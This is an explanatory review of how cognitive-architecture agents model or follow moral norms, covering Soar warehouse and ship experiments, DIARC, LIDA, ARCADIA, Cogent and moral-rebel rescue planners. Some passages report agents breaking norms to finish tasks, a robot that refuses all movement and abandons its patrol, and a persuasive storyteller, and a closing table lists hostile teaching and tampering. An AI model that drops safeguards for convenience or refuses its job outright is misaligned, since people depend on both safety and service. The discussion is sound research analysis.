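There appears to be no ACT-R or Soar model fitted to data on human moral judgement. Hajdas searched five databases for work on morality or ethics in cognitive architectures, including ACT-R and Soar by name. Of the nine implementations that met his criteria, the three that modelled human moral reasoning used Clarion, eBICA and MONE. The ACT-R and Soar systems he found were artificial agents, not intended as models of how people judge.

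Hajdas's review is fairly weak evidence that no ACT-R or Soar model of moral reasoning exists. It is a bachelor's thesis that one person completed in ten weeks, and it omits work on moral reasoning in ICARUS, an architecture Langley helped develop. It could have missed an ACT-R or Soar model too.

The ICARUS work treats morality as a special case of everyday cognition, so an agent would reason about a lie with the same mechanisms it uses to plan a journey. If this is right, ACT-R and Soar may already have many of the mechanisms they need. An ACT-R model of the footbridge case could have a rule for pushing compete with a rule for refusing, and predict both the choice and the response time. A Soar model could compare the consequences in a substate. For either model, researchers would need to supply the moral knowledge and test the result against human data, as Bretz and Sun did in Clarion.

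### From matching judgements to having values

Even if a Clarion, ACT-R or Soar model matched human moral ratings perfectly, an agent containing the model might not have human values. For example, if a robot has one module that rates actions and another that selects whichever action delivers the parcel fastest, it could rate an action as wrong and still carry it out.

People do something similar when they lie or steal and feel guilty afterwards, but their judgements usually have at least some influence on what they want to do. Philosophers disagree about whether moral judgements must have this influence. Strong internalists hold that nobody can make a moral judgement without being motivated by it to some extent, according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral judgment and motivation*. Whether or not they are right, producing ratings is not enough to give a program values. If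 they are right, a program that only produces ratings is not making moral judgements, and otherwise it may be making them without caring about them.

A model that matches human judgement can also reproduce human mistakes. A utilitarian would say that participants who left the convoy alone let 1,000 people die to spare 100, but MoralDM counts their answer as correct. Wilson and Scheutz's model reproduces a preference for relatives and members of one's own group, which hospitals would not want in a triage robot.

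Departures from utilitarian calculation are not always mistakes. *A reinforcement-learning meta-control architecture* (2023) attributes the robustness of human moral decisions partly to people's use of both rules and cost-benefit reasoning, and tries to reproduce that combination in a machine. For example, a rule against pushing people off bridges is useful to someone who may have miscalculated whether the trolley will stop. Data on human moral judgements cannot settle which departures to copy, because they don't show whether those judgements are right.

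### Prediction on new dilemmas

Modellers can reply that a good fit is only a first step, and that a model should be tested on whether it predicts judgements about dilemmas its designers did not use to build it. *How Formal Models Can Illuminate Mechanisms of Moral Judgment and Decision Making* lists better prediction as a benefit of mathematical models, along with revealing hidden components of a decision. Successful prediction would answer much of the worry about hand-set numbers. If a modeller fixed μ at 4 after studying the footbridge case, and the same value correctly predicted judgements about organ donation and wartime bombing, it would reflect something general about how people judge harm.

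MoralDM comes closest to passing this test. In a third experiment, Dehghani and colleagues formed 254 libraries, each containing one to seven of the eight scenarios from the first experiment, and tested the analogy component on the scenarios left out of each library. As the library grew, the component answered more often and gave more correct answers. The proportion of wrong answers rose from 18 to 25 per cent, but the change was not statistically significant. The test cases came from the same two psychological studies as the library, and in all of them people had chosen the option with the lower utility, so more varied dilemmas would be a much harder test.

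Wilson and Scheutz applied their empathy model to a second study, in which the person on the side track belonged to the participant's group and participants could also sacrifice themselves to save everyone. The model correctly ranked killing the group member as the least popular option. But Wilson and Scheutz already knew that participants were reluctant to choose this option when deciding how the model would represent group membership, so this was not a blind prediction. As a more demanding test, they propose inferring a person's utilities from one judgement and using them to predict that person's judgement of another scenario.

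Bretz and Sun's second model covers a wider range of findings than its rival theory. This is better than fitting a single experiment, but it counts as prediction only where the modellers fixed the drives and other parameters before seeing the results.

Accurate prediction of moral judgements would be useful in itself, because a robot could avoid actions it expected people to object to. But a con artist also needs to predict what a victim will find suspicious, so this ability does not show that an agent shares people's values. To test whether an agent values human life, an experimenter would have to connect its judgements to its actions and give it a goal it could reach sooner by hurting someone.

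## Can a Soar agent keep to norms while doing a job?

A Soar robot has kept to a norm while patrolling a simulated warehouse, but only because people had put the norm into a form the robot could use and decided how much the norm should matter. Robert Wray, Steven Jones and John Laird of the Center for Integrated Cognition in Ann Arbor, Michigan, did the work with funding from the US Office of Naval Research. They study "constraint compliance", which means doing a task while respecting the norms that apply to it.

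### Why real norms are hard to apply

Wray, Jones and Laird (2023), in *Computational-level Analysis of Constraint Compliance for General Intelligence*, compare driving a car with solving a Sudoku. Unlike a driver, a Sudoku player sees the whole problem, knows exactly what terms such as "row" and "column" mean, and has a few rules that always apply and never contradict one another.

Many norms are vague. Someone told to "use caution near pedestrians" has to decide what caution involves and what distance counts as near. A programmer could write one interpretation into a self-driving car, but Wray and colleagues expect this to fail once the car meets a situation the programmer did not foresee.

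Norms also rarely specify the context in which they apply. For example, "Do not pass on the right" makes sense in countries where people drive on the right, but mostly doesn't where they drive on the left. A person who moves from Michigan to London can adjust with a little thought and practice, but software that mixes traffic rules with its knowledge of how to drive is much harder to adapt.

Even a precise norm can concern something the driver cannot directly observe. American learners are taught to stay three seconds behind the car in front on a dry road. A speedometer shows the car's speed, but most cars have no instrument for this gap, so complying adds to the work of driving, because the driver has to keep looking, estimating and adjusting.

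Finally, norms conflict with each other and with the task, often when there is little time to think. If another car cuts in, the three-second gap disappears. Braking hard would restore it soonest, but in heavy traffic the driver probably does better to maintain speed and let the gap grow slowly, knowingly breaking the norm for a while. Wray and colleagues conclude that a ranking of norms fixed in advance cannot settle every such conflict.

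### From a written norm to an action

They divide the process into steps. An agent that follows the three-second rule might go through them like this:

| Step | What the agent does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Internalisation | Translates the norm into its own concepts and stores it | Connects "following" with its representation of other cars |
| Context mapping | Finds the stored norms that are relevant now | Recalls the rule on a dry road with traffic |
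| Grounding | Connects the norm to particular objects | Applies the rule to the blue van ahead and measures the gap |
| Planning | Works out possible courses of action | Considers slowing down, changing lanes or carrying on |
| Selection | Compares them in the light of the task and the norms | Prefers to slow down slightly |
| Conflict mitigation | Ranks or ignores norms, or looks for a new plan | Lets the gap grow slowly after a car cuts in |

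Here a norm can add options as well as remove them, whereas the rules in an ordinary constraint problem such as Sudoku only remove them. If the agent can't tell how far away the van is, it can consider taking a measurement, which it would have had no reason to do for the journey alone.

Jones and Wray (2024), in *Toward Constraint Compliant Goal Formulation and Planning*, report that a Soar program now runs through the whole sequence, but they describe their solutions to all the steps as "placeholders". For internalisation, a person enters the norm in a specially designed language, and a tool stores it in Soar's memory for general facts. The agent does not work out the norm itself from the highway code or other drivers' behaviour. The group has since developed a more general method for grounding, and the warehouse experiment was an attempt to improve planning.

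The hardest part of keeping to a norm may be discovering it. *NormGym* (2026) tested whether AI agents could infer an unknown norm by interacting with other agents while completing a task. OpenAI's language model GPT-5.6 Sol completed the task and followed the norm in 44.0 per cent of cases, and in 90.7 per cent when the researchers told it the norm. Anthropic's Opus 5 completed 95.7 per cent of the tasks but also followed the norm in only 55.3 per cent. These systems are very different from Soar, so the figures don't predict how a Soar agent would do, but they suggest that an agent given its norms in advance avoids a large part of the problem.

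### A speed limit against a life

The 2023 prototype extends an existing Soar agent that, like Rosie, learns tasks from instruction. Once the agent has grounded a norm, it represents it as a goal. For example, a speed limit becomes the goal of staying below that speed. The agent can then plan with its existing methods, using Soar's preferences to express how well each plan meets the norms.

Wray and colleagues consider this agent driving in a medical emergency. The speed limit favours a slower plan, while a general directive to preserve human life favours a faster one. These preferences contradict each other, so Soar reaches an impasse. Soar already detects contradictory preferences in this way, so the researchers did not have to build a separate detector for conflicts between norms.

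As in the conflict between the doctor's order and the infection-control rule, Soar does not rank the two norms. The agent needs further knowledge of the world to resolve the conflict. In this case, it needs to know that preserving life is more important than respecting a speed limit, and it can ask its instructor if it doesn't know this. Wray and colleagues present the case as an illustration and report no measurements of how well the prototype handles it.

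If the agent does not realise that its passenger is having a heart attack, no impasse occurs and it drives to the hospital at the legal speed, much as the delivery robot would overlook the patients in the former storeroom. Even when it notices the conflict, "life before speed limits" is a crude answer, because driving fast past a school endangers other lives. The same directive protects both the passenger and the people near the school, so the agent would have to weigh the risks to each.

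### One norm, coded in two ways

Jones and Wray's robot patrols the edge of a maritime warehouse, simulated as a grid of cells. It has to visit a certain fraction of the border cells and return to its starting point within a maximum number of moves. Crates block its way, and cells with barrels take twice as long to cross. The norm is to avoid entering a cell occupied by a person. Jones and Wray treat this as courtesy, like respecting someone's personal space, and do not simulate injuries.

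The robot plans its route with A*, a standard search method that repeatedly extends whichever partial route has the lowest sum of the cost so far and the estimated cost of finishing. If the estimate is never too high, the first complete route that A\* selects is the cheapest. In symbols,

f = g + h

where g is the cost so far and h is the estimate. Programs that search a grid often use the distance to the destination for h, but a patrol ends where it begins, so this distance would be zero at the outset. Jones and Wray instead use the number of border cells the robot still has to visit or its distance from the start, whichever is larger.

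The norm can enter this search as a prohibition or as a cost. A prohibition makes moving into an occupied cell illegal, so A* treats the cell like a wall. A cost leaves the move legal but adds to the path's total. In one of Jones and Wray's examples, going round a person costs 4, while going straight through costs 2 for the two moves, plus the cost of disturbing the person. The robot goes through if disturbing the person costs 1, for a total of 3, but goes round if it costs 3, for a total of 5.

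Jones and Wray call the prohibition deontological and the cost utilitarian, but both are simplified versions of those moral theories. The "utilitarian" robot uses a number that someone has given it instead of estimating how much a person minds being disturbed.

### What the robot did

The researchers used two scenarios. In the consensus scenario, the robot can easily avoid people, and the right route is meant to be obvious. In the dilemma, avoiding people makes the patrol much longer. A robot with a penalty for not avoiding people goes round them in the consensus scenario if the penalty is above 4, and in the dilemma if it is above 8 and the robot has enough moves.

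A robot with a cost of 6 therefore avoids disturbing people in the first scenario but not in the second. Jones and Wray think this can be appropriate for a courtesy, which people may reasonably set aside when it becomes too burdensome. But with a cost of 2, the robot disturbs people even when it could easily avoid them.

The table shows what happened in the main runs. The number of decisions measures how much work Soar had to do.

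| Scenario | Treatment of the norm | Decisions | Avoided people? | Completed patrol? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Prohibition | 5,055 | Yes | Yes |
| Easy | Cost of 2 | 587 | No | Yes |
| Easy | Cost of 9 | 5,915 | Yes | Yes |
| Easy | Cost of 2, with self-monitoring | 6,928 | Yes | Yes |
| Dilemma | Prohibition | 3,639 | Yes, by not moving | No |
| Dilemma | Cost of 5 | 1,448 | No | Yes |
| Dilemma | Cost of 9 | 14,654 | No | Yes |
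| Dilemma | Prohibition, with self-monitoring | 3,913 | No | Yes |

In the dilemma, the robot with a cost of 9 passes through an occupied cell, even though 9 is above the threshold of 8, because the number of moves is limited. The route that avoids everyone takes 30 moves, and Jones and Wray discuss a patrol that allows only 29. The robot would prefer the longer route but can't complete it in time. It probably had to examine many routes round people before choosing one through an occupied cell, which would explain why it needed ten times as many decisions as the robot with a cost of 5.

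The robot with the prohibition had no such alternative. It found no legal route that was short enough, so it stayed where it was. If the robots were scored only on following the norm, this one would do best in the dilemma, although it did none of its job.

### Who decides when the norm gives way?

Jones and Wray then added a form of self-monitoring, in which the robot checks its own plan and may change how it applies the norm. They wrote one version for the prohibition and another for the cost.

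If the robot with the prohibition can't find a suitable route, it allows itself to disturb one person and plans again. In the dilemma, it then passes through one person's cell and completes the patrol, which takes only 274 more decisions than failing did. It still follows the norm for everyone else.

The version that adjusts the cost deals with a norm that has too little influence. If the robot's plan enters an occupied cell, the robot checks whether the cost of doing so is 4 or less and whether it has moves to spare. If both are true, it raises the cost to 5 and makes a new plan, which it adopts if it can still complete the patrol. A robot that began with a cost of 2 now goes round the person in the easy scenario. Jones and Wray reason that knowledge of a norm should be able to affect behaviour, so a cost too low to make any difference should be reconsidered. The robot needs almost twelve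 times as many decisions to do this as it did when it went through the occupied cell.

Self-monitoring lets the robot detect when a norm makes its job impossible or has no effect, but the researchers decided what it should do next. They assumed the patrol was critical and disturbing people mattered less, and the robot acts on that assumption without assessing it. They also supplied the numbers 4 and 5, which suit the easy scenario. In the dilemma, where the threshold is 8, raising the cost to 5 leaves the route unchanged.

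This matters more for serious norms than for courtesies. If entering an occupied cell meant running someone over, a robot that relaxed the prohibition whenever it could not finish its patrol would be dangerous. The procedure would work the same way in either case, so someone has to tell the robot which norms it may relax and for which tasks.

The two codings also differ after the researchers have made them more flexible. Suppose that avoiding a person's space takes 20 extra moves and the robot has 25 to spare. If the norm is a prohibition that the robot may relax only when necessary, it goes around the person. If the norm is a penalty of 9, the robot goes through the person's space, because 20 extra moves outweigh the penalty. With only 10 moves to spare, the robot goes through under either coding. A relaxable prohibition therefore suits a norm that should give way only to necessity, while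 a penalty suits one that should also give way to convenience.

Choosing the penalty for breaking a norm is difficult because the robot can't measure it. The robot can learn how much longer a barrel takes to cross by crossing one, but driving through someone's cell doesn't show how much that should count against a shorter patrol. Jones and Wray suggest that an agent that doesn't know the penalty might treat the norm as a prohibition by default. This avoids breaking the norm but may not prevent bad consequences, since the robot that stood still in the dilemma was following a prohibition.

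### How far the warehouse result goes

The experiment covers one social norm, one task and one planning method. Jones and Wray imagine the same robot checking people's identification and escorting them through the warehouse, but the patrol doesn't show how the norm would work in those jobs. An escort has to stay near someone, so the robot would need to know when personal space matters and when closeness is part of the task. This is the problem of context again, which the patrol doesn't test because it has only one context.

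The grid also makes the norm much easier to apply than it would be in a real warehouse, because a person is either in a cell or not, and the robot never has to decide how close is too close. The agent can work when it sees only part of the room, by planning for that part, moving and planning again. But Jones and Wray leave more realistic conditions, including time pressure, to future work.

Chunking turned the robot's planning into rules, but the rules did not transfer to similar situations because the robot had reasoned about particular cells rather than general ideas such as a blocked aisle or a person working. Someone who learns to walk round a colleague at one desk can do the same at the next without relearning it. Jones and Wray suggest planning with more abstract descriptions, which might allow the same kind of transfer but would give up the guarantee that A* finds the optimal route.

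The robot also lacks the knowledge that lets a person recognise a hopeless task. If crates block off half the room, a warehouse worker knows at once that someone must fetch a forklift, but the robot searches every possible route before it discovers that it can't succeed.

The results also don't show that people would approve of the agent's choices. Loreggia and colleagues compared decisions in a similar grid with human ones in 2022, but Jones and Wray have not yet done so. People in the warehouse might find the behaviour produced by a penalty of 5 sensible, rude or excessively polite.

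### Beyond the warehouse

Soar's *Publications* page lists two later papers by the group on related problems. Both set out what an agent would need without reporting a new Soar agent. In *Requirements for Recognition and Rapid Response to Unfamiliar Events*, Wray, Jones and Laird (2025) discuss situations that an agent's designers did not provide for, such as snow on the road for a lane-following system that has never encountered it. They propose, but have not implemented, an agent that quickly appraises any situation in general terms, including how new and urgent it is and how much control the agent has. These appraisals would help the agent decide whether to act immediately or stop to plan. They also include normative significance, which Soar's earlier model of emotion left out.

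Jones, Wray and Laird (2026), in *Requirements for Aligned, Dynamic Resolution of Conflicts in Operational Constraints*, return to conflicts between norms. They explain that they had learned from their prototypes how much knowledge an agent would need to resolve such conflicts, so they set aside particular solutions to identify the kinds of knowledge required. They did this by simulating an unmanned ship's decisions with a Python program, not a Soar agent.

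In one scenario, the ship has urgent orders to return to base when it learns that a sailor has fallen overboard. It turns back to search but has limited fuel. The researchers ran 1,000 simulations with different weights for rescuing the sailor and for returning safely. Some weights gave a good balance between the two, but in some runs with those weights, the ship found the sailor and then left without completing the rescue because fuel had become more important.

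Jones and colleagues argue that this violates the norm that anyone who spots a person in danger must rescue them. They therefore tried a policy that lets the ship give up the search if it has not seen the sailor and can't safely continue, but requires it to complete the rescue once it has seen the sailor. This performed nearly as well overall. Under this policy, the agent weighs the norm against other considerations during the search but treats it as a strict ban on leaving after the sighting, so it needs to know when to switch. The warehouse robot always treated a norm in whichever of these two ways its programmers had chosen.

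In another scenario, pirates attack four merchant ships at once, and the unmanned ship can protect only one. It has the same duty to each of them, so ranking its duties doesn't help it choose. The researchers compared three strategies over 1,000 simulations: go to the nearest ship, go to the one with the highest likely ransom, or combine the ransom with the chance of arriving in time. The combined strategy saved the most ransom on average, as expected, because it was designed to account for both factors that determine the amount saved. The comparison does not show that ransom is the right measure, and a captain might care more about which crew was in the greatest danger.

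The choice also depends on up-to-date information. In a variation, command informs the agent by memo that more merchant ships now carry water cannons and can defend themselves. An agent that ignores the memo wastes its help on ships that don't need it and leaves others exposed. The agent also has to judge its sources, because it should not give a random social media post the same weight as the memo.

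Sometimes the best solution is to remove the conflict. In the last scenario, the ship has to stop a pirate attack and inspect an unidentified object drifting in the shipping lane. It could send a small aerial drone to mark the object with a beacon, so that the ship can deal with the pirates first and come back to the object later. The drone was meant for tracking lifeboats, so the agent has to recognise that it can serve another purpose. Jones and colleagues describe this solution without reporting simulation results.

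They identify seven kinds of knowledge that such decisions require, including how people interpret different norms, what actions are possible and how reliable a piece of information is. None of the ten earlier approaches they compare covers all seven. However, they did not ask people what the ship should do, because they considered it obvious which information was relevant. That assumption is plausible for the sailor in the water, but less so for the choice between four ships under attack.

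## What have other moral agents built on cognitive architectures done?

Besides the warehouse robot, researchers have built moral agents on ACT-R, Soar, LIDA, DIARC (an architecture for robots), ARCADIA (which gives attention a central role) and Cogent (a platform for programming agents). Most of these agents do what their programmers intended in one narrow setting. Their tests don't show whether the same moral concern would affect how the agent behaves in a second task.

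Scheutz (2017) wrote in *The Case for Explicit Ethical Agents* that no cognitive architecture yet had even rudimentary moral competence, which he defined as the ability to judge situations by moral principles and make sound decisions. He was presumably asking for more than a few built-in rules, since he helped develop DIARC and the LIDA agent was already two years old.

| Agent | What it chooses | Source of the norm | Test |
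|---|---|---|---|
| Campus robot (DIARC) | Whether to photograph the people in a room | A rule the researchers wrote | Plans for four kinds of room |
| Home-service robot (Soar) | Whether to grant, alter or refuse a request for food | Utilities inspired by Asimov's laws | Whether it picks the highest utility |
| Care agent (LIDA) | Whether to finish feeding a patient when it hears a call | Simple constraints | A simulation without a stated measure |
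| Key carrier (ARCADIA) | Whether to pick up a forbidden key | Labels the researchers assigned | Whether it leaves the key alone |
| Storyteller (ACT-R) | Which prepared reply to give | Virtue ethics | Questionnaires from 64 users |
| Drone agents (Cogent) | Whether to carry out a lethal strike | Duties in one agent, consequences in another | Inspection of the reasoning on screen |
| Moral rebels (a planner) | Whether to interrupt an assigned rescue for another victim | Hand-written rules | 1,000 random scenarios |

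### Refusing a request

DIARC robots take most of their goals from what people say to them. An earlier version could already refuse forbidden actions, but a forbidden action was forbidden everywhere, and the robot considered only the immediate effects of what it did. It might therefore start a task that would later require something forbidden. Jackson, Li and colleagues (2021), in *An Integrated Approach to Context-Sensitive Moral Cognition in Robot Cognitive Architectures*, added a planner that checks the whole task in advance, and a laser-based system that recognises what kind of room the robot is in. The planner treats a prohibition as a condition on every step k of a plan:

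not (C_k and x_k)

C is the context, such as being in a washroom, and x is the forbidden action or state.

In the test, the robot was told to report who was in a corridor, a lab, a study room and a washroom. Its only method was to make a noise to get people's attention, take a picture and then report. In the first three places, the planner returned these three steps. In the washroom, where a rule forbade taking pictures, the planner found no permitted plan and identified the conflict between the picture and the location as the reason.

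The robot never carried out these plans. To avoid gathering students during the pandemic, the researchers replayed recorded laser scans instead. They also did not turn the planner's explanation into a spoken refusal, leaving that for future work. The test shows that the planner follows the rule when it has correct information about the room, but not how well a robot would protect people's privacy.

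The rule protects privacy only indirectly, because it restricts where the robot is, not whom it photographs. A robot in the corridor could still take a picture through the open washroom door. As written, the rule can also be too strict, since it forbids the robot to be in the washroom once it has taken a picture, even if it took the picture elsewhere. A robot that photographed the lab as part of a longer plan might then not be allowed to deliver soap to the washroom.

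The home-service robot can compromise as well as refuse. According to Hajdas, in 2017 Chien Van Dang and colleagues gave this Soar agent data about people's health and had simulated family members ask it for food. It could obey, disobey or obey in part by suggesting something else. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone with diabetes asks for cake and the agent assigns a utility of 2 to serving it, 4 to refusing and 6 to offering fruit. An agent that picks the highest utility would offer fruit.

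The researchers counted a run as successful if the agent ranked its options and chose the one with the highest utility. This checks whether the program works as designed, so the agent would also have passed by serving cake if the researchers had given cake a utility of 9.

Hajdas calls the agent utilitarian but also says that it follows simple constraints inspired by Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. In these fictional laws, a robot must not harm people or let them come to harm, must obey people unless this would cause harm, and must protect itself unless this conflicts with the other two duties. Such a strict ranking is not utilitarian, because any harm to health would override any wish, whereas a utilitarian robot might serve birthday cake to someone who tolerates it badly. In *Application of modified Asimov's laws to the agent of home service robot* (2018), Van Dang, Jun and colleagues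 later adapted the laws for a Soar agent that considers people's health when delivering food, particularly the health of elderly and ill people.

### Interruptions and temptations

In 2015, Tamas Madl and Stan Franklin used LIDA to build an agent that cares for simulated patients. According to Hajdas, the agent has to decide whether to finish feeding a patient when it hears a call that may be urgent.

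This is a modest version of what LIDA's developers had in mind. Wallach and colleagues had earlier distinguished two ways of building moral machines. Top-down designers start with a rule or theory, such as the Ten Commandments or utilitarianism, and work out how to program it. Bottom-up designers let the machine develop its standards through learning or simulated evolution. Wallach and colleagues expected that machines would eventually need both, using principles to correct what they had learned.

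The care agent has only simple constraints because Madl and Franklin thought that utilitarianism and hybrid approaches were too difficult to implement, especially when an action affects several people. But a call that interrupts a meal can easily affect two people. Distinguishing urgent from non-urgent calls removes most of the difficulty. In a simulation the programmer can label the calls, whereas a human carer has to judge from a distant voice whether someone has fallen or wants the window closed.

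The key carrier deals with temptation. In *There Is No Agency Without Attention*, Bello and Bridewell (2017) objected that AI research had reduced agency to maximising reward, while lawyers and many other scholars connect it with personal accountability. We usually hold people accountable for acts they could have resisted, so self-control is relevant to agency in this sense. Hajdas reports that Bello and Bridewell regard self-control as a foundation for following any ethical theory, whether it concerns duties, consequences or virtues.

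In their ARCADIA model, an agent on a small grid is carrying a green key to its base and comes across a yellow one. Carrying the green key counts as moral and picking up the yellow one as immoral. The run succeeds if the agent leaves the yellow key where it is. The researchers coded in advance that the two actions conflict, and they acknowledge that the model is incomplete.

Neither key is inherently better, so swapping the labels would produce an agent with equal self-control in pursuing the yellow key. The model also needs a better representation of desires, which Bello and Bridewell plan to develop. Leaving a key takes little self-control if the agent hardly wants it. A more informative experiment would make the yellow key gradually more attractive and record when the agent gave in.

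### An open-minded storyteller

Augello and colleagues' agent is the only one of the six whose moral conduct consists of talking. Users talk to an animated character connected to ACT-R, which chooses among prepared replies. When a user mentions an idea, ACT-R makes related memories easier to retrieve, so the agent does not have to follow a fixed script. In one conversation, it insists that a user wear a mask but stops after the user reports an allergy.

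The agent follows a form of virtue ethics, which judges conduct by the character it expresses. Its virtue is open-mindedness. According to Hajdas, the researchers chose it partly because Aristotle thought a speaker's good character makes an argument more persuasive. Open-mindedness is therefore also a persuasion technique for the agent, and its designers would have a reason to drop it if stubbornness were more persuasive.

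They asked 64 participants how ethical, persuasive and engaging the agent was. They concluded that virtue ethics made users more inclined to re-examine their beliefs, though the small sample limits how far this applies to other people. Some participants also noticed that the agent's storytelling didn't fit its moral stance.

This is the only one of the six agents whose researchers asked users about it, which matters because the agent is meant to influence people. But the questionnaires measured users' impressions of the agent, not whether it would act in their interest, and a dishonest agent could also get excellent ratings for ethics, persuasiveness and engagement.

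### Two moral theories on one platform

*Cogent* (Sivaraj and Yilmaz, 2019) presents a platform for building agents that make moral decisions in different ways. The platform uses a theory of coherence, which treats a decision as a search for the set of beliefs and aims that fit together best. It represents these beliefs and aims as nodes in a network. Nodes that support each other raise each other's activation, and nodes that conflict lower it, until the network settles. An Auburn University thesis on the platform, also titled *Cogent*, describes this process as satisfying many constraints in parallel.

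Hajdas describes an agent that must decide whether a military drone should carry out a strike that might kill civilians but would have a large benefit. In a network for this case, "prevent the attack" could support "strike", and "do not kill civilians" could oppose it. The network will tend to settle on the strike if the modeller strengthens the first connection, and against it if the modeller strengthens the second.

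Yilmaz and Sivaraj built one agent that follows duties and another that considers consequences, and inspected their reasoning with the platform's visual display. An engineer can use the display to find out that an agent has ignored civilians. It can't determine how much civilians should count, which the modeller has already decided by choosing a theory and setting the connections. Yilmaz and Sivaraj suggest that future agents might choose between ethical models themselves, but an agent would then need a further standard for choosing.

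### Leaving one victim to save another

Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026) tested the agents in *Moral Rebel Agents* far more thoroughly than these six were tested. They relate their work to research on cognitive systems, but the agents don't run on a cognitive architecture. The agents use a hierarchical task network planner, which breaks a task into smaller ones until it reaches actions the agent can carry out. Hand-written rules then change the plan for moral reasons during a mission.

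Each mission takes place on a grid of 20 by 20 cells with five victims and five hazard zones, which represent dangers such as fire or flooding. A user assigns the agent one victim to rescue. Every victim has a deadline of 45 time units, after which the agent can no longer save them. The rescue vehicle holds two people, and the agent considers an extra rescue only if the victim is within five cells of its position.

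Five versions of the agent attempted the same 1,000 missions. The table shows how often each version rescued the assigned victim when entering a hazard zone broke a norm but took no extra time.

| Agent | Makes extra rescues | Avoids hazards | Protects the assigned rescue | Assigned victim rescued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amoral | No | No | No | 100% |
| Utilitarian | Yes | No | No | 63.3% |
| Deontic | No | Yes | No | 81.1% |
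| Utilitarian-deontic | Yes | Yes | No | 50.7% |
| Dutiful | Yes | Yes | Yes | 81.1% |

The dutiful agent makes a detour only if it can still reach the assigned victim in time. Keeping this commitment did not reduce the total number of people it saved. It rescued an average of 1.54 people per mission, compared with 1.36 for the utilitarian-deontic agent, which lacks this check.

This is a weaker argument against utilitarianism than it seems, because the utilitarian agents do not look far ahead. They calculate the utility of a situation as

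U = 100 × rescued + 50 × carried − 100 × dead − hazard exposure − time

Suppose another victim, Sheila, is four safe moves away. Picking her up adds 50 and the moves subtract 4, so the agent makes the detour for a gain of 46. The calculation stops once Sheila is in the vehicle, so it leaves out the 100 that would be subtracted if John's deadline expired on the way back and he died. An agent that compared complete missions would find that saving Sheila but losing John saves nobody extra. The dutiful agent's check may largely make up for this omission.

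The hazard rule also has a drawback, since the deontic agent failed to rescue the assigned victim in almost a fifth of missions, while the amoral agent always succeeded. The five hazard zones cover up to 80 of the grid's 400 cells, so in many of these failures the victim may have been inside one. An absolute rule against entering burning buildings is odd for a rescue vehicle, though it would make sense for a delivery robot.

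In another set of runs, entering a hazard cell took six time units instead of one. The amoral agent's success rate then fell to 72.6 per cent, below the deontic agent's 81.3 per cent, so following the norm also helped the agent do its job. Comparing the agents only under these conditions could have made obeying the norm look more effective than it was.

### What the agents show about values

The first of the four tests for a value is whether an evaluation changes a choice. The moral rebels give the clearest evidence, because all five share a planner and a set of missions, and only their moral rules differ. The DIARC experiment compares the washroom with other rooms but doesn't report a run in the washroom without the rule. The rule still almost certainly made the difference, because the planner listed it as part of the conflict.

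Values or rules that apply across many kinds of task are much harder to find. The DIARC rule comes closest in its design, because the planner would apply it to any task that required a picture, such as finding a lost bag or checking for a leak. However, Jackson and colleagues tested it only on the task of reporting occupants. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues acknowledge that their rules refer to victims and hazards, so other kinds of work would need new ones. The ARCADIA agent's dislike is specific to the yellow key, so it wouldn't guide the agent in tasks without one.

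When values and goals conflict, most of these agents follow a fixed priority. The DIARC robot would refuse to take a picture in the washroom even if someone had collapsed there and a doctor needed to see them. The dutiful agent would keep to its assigned victim even if the detour could save two others. The home-service robot comes closest to weighing values against each other, because it could use its utilities to trade off a person's wishes against their health. To show that it does this, researchers would need to vary the seriousness of the illness and the strength of the wish separately, and see whether the robot's answer changed at a sensible point.

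### The Delft review

Hajdas, working alone, reviewed these six agents and the three models of human moral judgement for a bachelor's thesis at Delft. Hajdas found that the nine systems use nine different architectures, share no benchmark and mostly rely on moral theories coded in advance. Only MONE learned its norms. The thesis concludes that cognitive architectures are "conditionally suitable" for moral reasoning, mainly because people can follow how they reach decisions.

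Hajdas used Google's NotebookLM to help find relevant passages in the studies, and some details in the review are wrong. The review describes the DIARC robot as enforcing social distancing during the pandemic, but the pandemic was only the reason for replaying recorded data. It also describes the robot as justifying its refusals, but Jackson and colleagues left that for later work. Hajdas meant to exclude systems with neural networks but included MONE, which uses them.

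The claim about nine architectures is correct for the chosen sample but makes the field look more fragmented than it is. Researchers build on earlier work, though mostly within their own groups. Van Dang's group used Soar again in 2018, and Wray, Jones and Laird have used it for their work on norms. Jackson and colleagues extended DIARC's existing moral reasoning.

The finding about benchmarks is better supported. A questionnaire about a storyteller, a plan for a washroom and a count of rescued victims cannot be compared on a common scale. Hajdas recommends giving different architectures the same moral tasks, and the rescue missions would be a reasonable start. Soar, LIDA and DIARC agents could attempt the same 1,000 missions as the planner. If they did no better than the planner, even on missions that required new norms, there would be little reason to use a cognitive architecture for this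 kind of decision.

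## Do the values or the safe conduct hold when conditions change?

The moral agents described so far mostly acted under conditions that their builders had prepared. The fourth test is harder, because a value must still guide the agent's choices after the agent has learned, and in conditions nobody prepared it for. The best evidence that a norm can survive such a change comes from a program outside ACT-R and Soar, which kept to 28 of 34 moral judgements although its teachers told it the opposite. Soar agents have done complicated jobs in changing environments, but Soar's own learning can cause an agent to lose a norm unless the designer takes precautions.

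Conditions can change in at least five ways. The examples in the table concern the hospital robot that should not wake patients.

| Change | Example | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unforeseen situation | Patients sleep in a former storeroom | The robot has the norm but does not apply it |
| The agent's own learning | A carefully chosen route becomes a habit | The habit leaves out the reason for the choice |
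| Hostile teaching | Visitors keep telling the robot that waking patients is good | The robot adopts the visitors' norm |
| Tampering | Someone alters the code that ranks outcomes | The robot uses what it knows about patients against them |
| Greater capability or open-ended work | The robot begins to plan whole night shifts | It reaches its goals in ways that no norm covers |

Better perception would protect the patients in the storeroom, because the robot still has its norm there, but it would not help if the robot had learned to disregard patients.

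### Unforeseen situations

Soar's most impressive record in a changing environment comes from TacAir-Soar, which simulates military pilots. Jones, Laird and colleagues (1999) report in *Automated Intelligent Pilots for Combat Flight Simulation* that it could carry out most of the missions that the US military flies in fixed-wing aircraft. In 1997 it flew all the US fixed-wing aircraft in Synthetic Theater of War, a continuous 48-hour training exercise. The simulated pilots pursued complex goals in real time, coordinated with people and other simulated forces, and accepted new orders in flight. Because the exercise was a real training event, it was a more demanding test than a patrol of a small simulated warehouse.

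However, people had written thousands of rules to prepare TacAir-Soar for what might happen in the air. Much of its robustness presumably came from how much these rules covered, but the fourth test is about situations they didn't cover.

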